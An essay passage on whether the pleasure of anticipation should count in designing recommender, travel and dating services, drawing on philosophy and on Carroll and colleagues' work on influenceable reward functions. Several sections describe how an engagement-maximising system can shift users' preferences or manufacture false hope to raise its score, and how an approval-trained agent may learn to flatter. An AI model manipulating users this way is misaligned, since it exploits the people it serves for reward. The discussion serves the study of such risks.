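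The wording of the question also matters. Asking "Knowing only what you knew then, would you buy it again?" comes closer to separating bad luck from a bad decision than asking "Are you glad you bought the ticket?", which leads people to judge the purchase by its result. The company should also ask people before the draw what they think their chances are, to find out whether their hope rests on the wrong odds. It needs to ask about the hope itself then too, because people's memories of an episode barely reflect how long it lasted, as Kahneman and colleagues found when they had people hold a hand in cold water.

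Surveying people at all three moments takes many requests when the effects are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two designs, a platform needs about 6,300 answers for each design. If half the people it contacts reply, one survey takes about 25,000 requests. If the same people are surveyed before, during and after, and half reply each time, only one in eight will answer all three surveys, so the platform would have to contact about 100,000 people and send about 300,000 requests.

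It could instead ask each person once, at a randomly chosen moment. That would take about 76,000 requests and give an average for each moment, but it wouldn't show whether the people who most enjoyed hoping also regretted it most. A small travel company could look for larger effects, since detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes only about 175 answers for each design. The questions might also affect the wait, because asking customers in March how much they are looking forward to a July trip reminds them of it.

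## Arguments over whether anticipation should count

A company that has asked travellers how they felt before, during and after a trip still has to decide how much weight to give each answer. People who agree on all the facts can disagree about whether a pleasant month of waiting makes someone's life go better, so more data won't settle the question. Some people think only outcomes count, and others think every pleasant moment does. A third group would count only what the person would endorse on reflection, and a fourth would let each person choose what counts.

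### Only outcomes count

The argument for counting only outcomes has two premises. The first is that people want the thing they hope for. Most people waiting for a reply on a dating site want the reply, and would be puzzled to hear that the waiting was the valuable part. The second is that a feeling about something good adds no value to it. If so, hope is useful only when it helps bring about the thing hoped for, perhaps by getting someone to write a better first message. A designer who accepts both premises should judge a travel site by the trips people take.

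The view that anticipation should not count is attractive because it is hard to exploit. A service can raise people's hopes with very little effort, but under this view it gets no credit for doing so.

Mountaineering challenges the premise that feelings along the way add nothing. A helicopter could take climbers to the same summit with much less suffering, but few would accept the ride. In *Because It Is There*, Loewenstein (1999) treated the sport as a challenge to utility theory and found that climbers who explain their motives more fully than his title does often mention meaning. The University of Mississippi's *Why Some Adventurers Chase Danger to Find Meaning* (2025) supports this, reporting that climbers get their deepest fulfilment from preparation, teamwork and managing risk well. The University of Arkansas' *Why Do Consumers Risk Their Lives to Climb Mountains* adds that the preparation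 includes months of training, and that reaching the summit is not the main source of satisfaction.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a general account of such activities in *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019), which builds on Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A marathon runner, for example, could take a taxi to the finish line but chooses to run. Nguyen distinguishes achievement play, in which people play to win, from striving play, in which they take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. He and his wife, for instance, are evenly matched at racquetball. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he might sensibly refuse because winning easily would spoil their games, whereas someone who cared only about winning would have no reason to refuse.

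Someone who thinks only outcomes count could reply that the outcome is "having climbed the mountain on foot", but then "having spent an evening looking at villas" is an outcome too, and the position excludes nothing. A better reply is that climbers and racquetball players value doing something, and looking forward to a thing isn't an activity in the same sense. This is partly right, because the examples support counting the pleasure of choosing and searching more directly than counting anticipation. Training for an expedition combines activity and anticipation. To separate them, a researcher would have to ask climbers whether they would enjoy the training as much if they knew the expedition had been cancelled.

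### Every pleasant moment counts

Others hold that how well a life goes depends on how it feels from moment to moment, and that it makes no difference when those moments occur. On this view, the pleasure of waiting for a trip counts in full. The people with free tickets in the Dutch lottery experiment were happier before the draw, and it is hard to see why losing should cancel days they had already enjoyed.

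Adding up the value of each moment can give anticipation a large share of the total. Suppose each day of a two-week holiday is 5 units better than a day at home, and looking forward to it adds half a unit a day for 180 days. The holiday is then worth 70 units and the anticipation 90.

Loewenstein (2009), in *That Which Makes Life Worthwhile*, objects to a proposal to measure a nation's welfare by the share of time its people spend in a mostly unpleasant state. The French took 21 more days of holiday a year than Americans. Even if that share were 10 percentage points lower on holiday, the extra days would lower the annual share by only 0.58 points, which he considers far too little. He points out that people call a trip to the Grand Canyon wonderful even when they spent most of it on dull and uncomfortable travel, and don't regard this as a mistake.

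Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known argument against counting pleasure alone. The machine stimulates your brain while you float in a tank, so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you believe they are real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do certain things, be a certain kind of person, and have contact with something beyond a man-made reality. If he is right, something other than how life feels must matter.

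People might refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine only because they are attached to the life they already have. Someone who learned that they had been in the machine since birth might well ask to stay. Even if Nozick's argument succeeds, it shows only that there is more to a good life than pleasure, so anticipation could still be part of one. The argument also has little force against someone who enjoys browsing holiday villas, because they know they are looking at pictures on a screen.

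Loewenstein raises an objection that is harder to answer, based on a study in which he and his colleagues followed 71 patients after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel into a bag. Patients with a permanent colostomy became happier over six months. Those who might later have the operation reversed did not, and on one of the two measures they became less happy. The researchers couldn't assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But a doctor who cared only about patients' happiness during those months would have some reason to prefer the permanent operation, and Loewenstein says that choosing it for that reason would obviously be wrong. The patients who could hope for a reversal were also less happy, so a system that learns preferences shouldn't assume that hope is pleasant.

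### What the person would endorse

Many people would want to count some pleasures of waiting and not others, and informed-preference theories of welfare offer a way to do so. On these theories, your welfare depends on getting what you would want if you knew the relevant facts and had time to think, because wants that come from ignorance are a poor guide to what is good for you. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the approach against several standard objections, including that nobody could feasibly reconstruct such preferences and that the approach assumes a rational agent hidden inside each of us.

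The approach explains why two people with the same click log might need different treatment. Ashton and Franklin call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. They contrast the guilty pleasure with the "righteous pleasure", which someone enjoys and is glad to enjoy. An evening of looking at villas could be a guilty pleasure for one person and a righteous pleasure for another. They argue that a recommender can't tell welcome changes in taste from manipulative ones from their causes alone, and must also learn the user's meta-preferences.

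Reflection may not settle the matter, because the same person may reflect differently at different times. In a paper on AI systems that change people's preferences, Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek has never pursued his greatest ambition, which is to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy. If an AI assistant persuaded him to try, he would find that he hated it. He would endorse the assistant's encouragement today, but not once he had become a poet.

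One might avoid the conflict by asking whether Derek would want to keep his ambition as a pleasant thought if he knew he would hate the life. But knowing this might stop him enjoying the thought, so full information can destroy the pleasure it is supposed to help us judge. The usual fix is to ask what the informed Derek would want for the Derek who doesn't know, much as the representatives chose for Ruth and Hugo. That seems to be the right question, although someone must then decide how much ignorance a person may reasonably want for themselves.

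### The person's own choice

Some people argue that individuals should decide for themselves whether anticipation counts. In their view, a competent adult has the final say over how to spend an evening, and a company doesn't gain that authority by predicting the adult accurately. They also hold that people can disagree about the value of hope without anyone being mistaken, so an expert would have nothing to correct. They conclude that a service should respect a person's choice to go on hoping.

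This differs from the assumption of revealed preference, which treats choices as evidence of what people prefer. A person's choice can determine what a service may do without showing what would make them happiest. For instance, Norma's decision to split the money deserves respect, even though it can't show whether she was glad to have the choice.

The weakness of deferring to people's choices is that the service usually designs the options. Someone who keeps scrolling because the next villa loads automatically has hardly exercised any authority. Edelman, who proposes a way to collect information about people's values, replies that people do know best, but that their revealed preferences don't settle what they value. A service could defer to a person's considered decision about what the service is for, instead of to each click. In practice this comes close to asking what people would endorse,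 but the two views still differ when someone makes a considered decision that the service expects them to regret.

### Three hard cases

Three examples show how far these views diverge. The holiday browser enjoys evenings spent looking at holidays but almost never books one. Hugo is hoping for a reply from a match who has left the dating site. Megan spends her Sundays searching for a farmhouse. She takes the search seriously but is unlikely ever to move, and she would stop enjoying it if the property site told her she was only looking.

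| What counts | Holiday browser | Hugo | Megan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only outcomes | Help them take a trip, or spend less time browsing | Tell him | Tell her |
| Every pleasant moment | Keep showing villas | Keep quiet, unless the news leads to something better | Keep quiet |
| What they would endorse | Show villas if they are glad of the evenings | Tell him, unless he would want not to know | Don't remind her, if she would want that and her plans don't depend on it |
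| Their own choice | Do as they ask | Follow the rule he chose in advance | Unclear, because asking her could spoil the search |

The holiday browser is the easiest of the three cases. If anything besides outcomes counts, a service may keep showing villas to someone who knows what they are doing and is glad of it. Hugo's case is harder because his pleasure depends on a false belief. A service that doesn't correct that belief puts him, for a week, in something like Nozick's experience machine, which he didn't choose to enter.

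Megan's case is harder because she may not believe anything false. Nguyen argues that striving players have to put their larger purpose out of mind. He describes a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly and enjoyed it so much that he kept giving his father money to prolong the game. The boy hadn't grasped that people have to play as though winning matters. An adult who always kept in mind that the struggle was the point would have to worry about winning too soon, and couldn't become absorbed.

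Nguyen argues that this is not self-deception, because players can still explain themselves when they step back. They made a move to win, and they wanted to win because the game is fun. They lost sight of part of this reasoning for a while, but it is coherent. Love is different, he argues, because someone who loves another person only for the pleasure it brings doesn't really love them, even if they forget that motive. Camp, discussing Nguyen's work, notes that milder versions of what game players do are common, as when people take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or for company.

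Nguyen's account suggests a test for Megan. If she could say on Monday morning that she looks at farmhouses because she enjoys it, the site does her no wrong by not reminding her on Sunday night. If she would say that she is moving next year, and has turned down a promotion because of it, her pleasure rests on a mistake and she needs to know. The comparison with games is imperfect, because people know when they have sat down to play Monopoly, but Megan may never have decided to start a game. Nguyen also says that players sometimes step back to ask whether they are having fun, and that they will end the game for a fire alarm or a message from a friend in trouble. A site that made it hard to stop would remove this safeguard.

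### When the system creates the hope

Hugo and Megan brought their hopes with them, but a system can also create the expectations that it then gets credit for satisfying. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a way to describe this. They write a person's reward as

R_θ(s, a, s′)

where *s* is the current situation, *a* is what the system does, and *s*′ is the situation that follows. The symbol θ stands for the person's state of mind, which covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and so can include an expectation. The system's actions can change θ as well as *s*. If the system scores each moment by the person's state of mind at that moment, it tries to maximise

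Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summing over moments *t*

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He values the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. The total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximises this total and plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time implicitly have this objective.

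The same example can be made with hope instead of conspiracy theories. Suppose someone gets 1 unit of pleasure from each evening on a travel site. The site then pesters them for two evenings about a trip of a lifetime, and they get no pleasure from either. From the third evening they believe that they will go this summer, and get 3 units an evening. On the thirty-first evening they work out that they can't afford the trip, and lose 80 units. Compared with leaving them alone, the campaign gives them less total pleasure over two evenings (0 units against 2), more over ten (24 against 10) and thirty (84 against 30), and less again over thirty-one (4 against 31).

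A site that reviewed its designs once a month would therefore keep the campaign. Waiting longer would expose this harm, but Carroll and colleagues show that no planning period reliably removes the incentive to influence people. A longer period can reveal delayed harms, such as clickbait eroding users' trust, but it also gives slower kinds of influence time to work. For example, the travel site might learn to start a new campaign after each disappointment.

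Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could use instead. Each either encourages some unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Scoring everything by the person's final state of mind would let a system score higher by changing how people look back on what happened. Hindsight training carries this risk whenever the system can affect the later rating. Scoring by their initial state of mind could hold them to wishes they have outgrown. A designer could also pick one state of mind as the correct one, such as the person's considered view, but would have to defend the choice. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

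They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. They also observe that one can retell Bob's story with the same numbers but make the influence seem welcome, so we can't tell from the mathematics whether anticipation is being served or manufactured.

A better test than whether the system caused the hope is whether the person would still have it if they knew what the service knows. A friend who mentions a concert also causes hope. Suppose a dating site's messages raise a user's estimate of their chances from 10% to 30%. If the true figure is 30%, the site has informed the user, and the added hope was justified from the start. If it is 10%, the site has led the user to overestimate their chances by 20 percentage points.

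Accurate information isn't quite enough, because a site can keep someone thinking about a trip constantly without saying anything false. Ashton and Franklin's meta-preferences help distinguish wanted prompts from unwanted ones. Someone who signed up for a countdown to their holiday wants the daily reminder, but someone who looked at one villa in January and has had forty emails about it since probably doesn't want those emails, even if they open most of them.

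### Rules for a service, and what they cost

Writers on recommenders mostly agree that clicks can't settle these questions. Jonathan Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani wrote a post about what "preferences" means in this field. According to CHAI's summary, *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want* (2022), we can't learn what people want or what is best for them by watching their choices. Khosrowi and Beck add that the usual defence of recommenders assumes that satisfying preferences makes people better off, and they call for a research programme to develop the missing theory of welfare. Stray and colleagues say entertainment contributes to wellbeing, but they regard long-term wellbeing as a major open problem, partly because systems would have to optimise for results months or years away. Services can't wait for these questions to be settled, but they could adopt some simple rules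 now.

The easiest rule to defend is never to sustain hope with false information. It suits anyone who cares only about outcomes, and most people would presumably endorse it on reflection. Even Hugo, before writing to anyone, would choose this rule if bad news would free him to write to someone else, because the second chance of a reply raises his average hope. If he could do nothing with the news and his hope is proportional to the odds, his average hope would be the same with or without the rule. The rule hurts people like Hugo once the bad news has arrived, and it hurts the company, whose site will look emptier without the profiles of people who have left. It also doesn't cover true statements that mislead, such as "14 people are looking at this villa" when all 14 are daydreaming.

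A travel site could label browsing as browsing, with one section for planning a trip and another for looking around, and judge the second by whether people are glad they came. The holiday browser would lose nothing. Megan might lose the pleasure of her Sundays, so the label should appear when people enter the section, not on every page. If the site stopped suggesting bookings, some people who came to daydream would miss out on a trip they would have loved.

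Asking people is the most direct way to learn whether they endorse their hopes, but as Schnabel (2020) points out, giving feedback takes effort from users, while having their clicks recorded takes none. The answers also depend on how the service asks. Loewenstein cites a survey about marriage and life satisfaction in which the correlation between the two answers was 0.32 when the question about life came first and 0.67 when the question about marriage came first. When an introduction announced both topics, the correlation fell to 0.18, apparently because people took the question about life to mean everything apart from their marriage. A site that asked "Are you planning a trip?" just before "Did you enjoy this evening?" could easily make a pleasant evening seem like a failure.

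People asked how an activity feels may also answer with what it means to them. During a run, Loewenstein asked his jogging partner whether he was enjoying it. The partner said yes, but after more questions admitted that he felt fairly bad. Loewenstein suggests judging a survey partly by whether respondents feel understood. He once told an airline that its telephone operator was courteous, but nobody asked him whether the operator was competent. A travel site could end its survey by asking, "Did we ask about what mattered to you?"

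**Some proposals would let users set the aim.** Someone could tell a site "help me book something by June" or "I just like looking". *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) argues that recommenders could represent people's preferences in plain language, which would give users more control. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) proposes "attention guardians", agents built on language models that would learn someone's values by discussing them instead of inferring them from behaviour. *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues) likewise argues that such agents could better respect users' privacy and autonomy. The person browsing holiday villas could tell such an agent why they look at them, if they know why.

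Of the four rules, this one best respects people's own choice, but it also requires the most from them. Many will never set an aim, so the service still needs a default, and a company paid per booking would obviously prefer one that leads to bookings. An agent that discusses people's hopes with them can also change those hopes, and if its developer trains it on their approval, it may learn to flatter their plans. Aims also go out of date. Someone who chose "I just like looking" when money was short might be ready to travel a year later, but would still see villas without prices. The site could ask again every few months, but Carroll and colleagues warn that updating a system's model of what someone wants may not undo the system's earlier influence, because the person may just repeat the preference it gave them.
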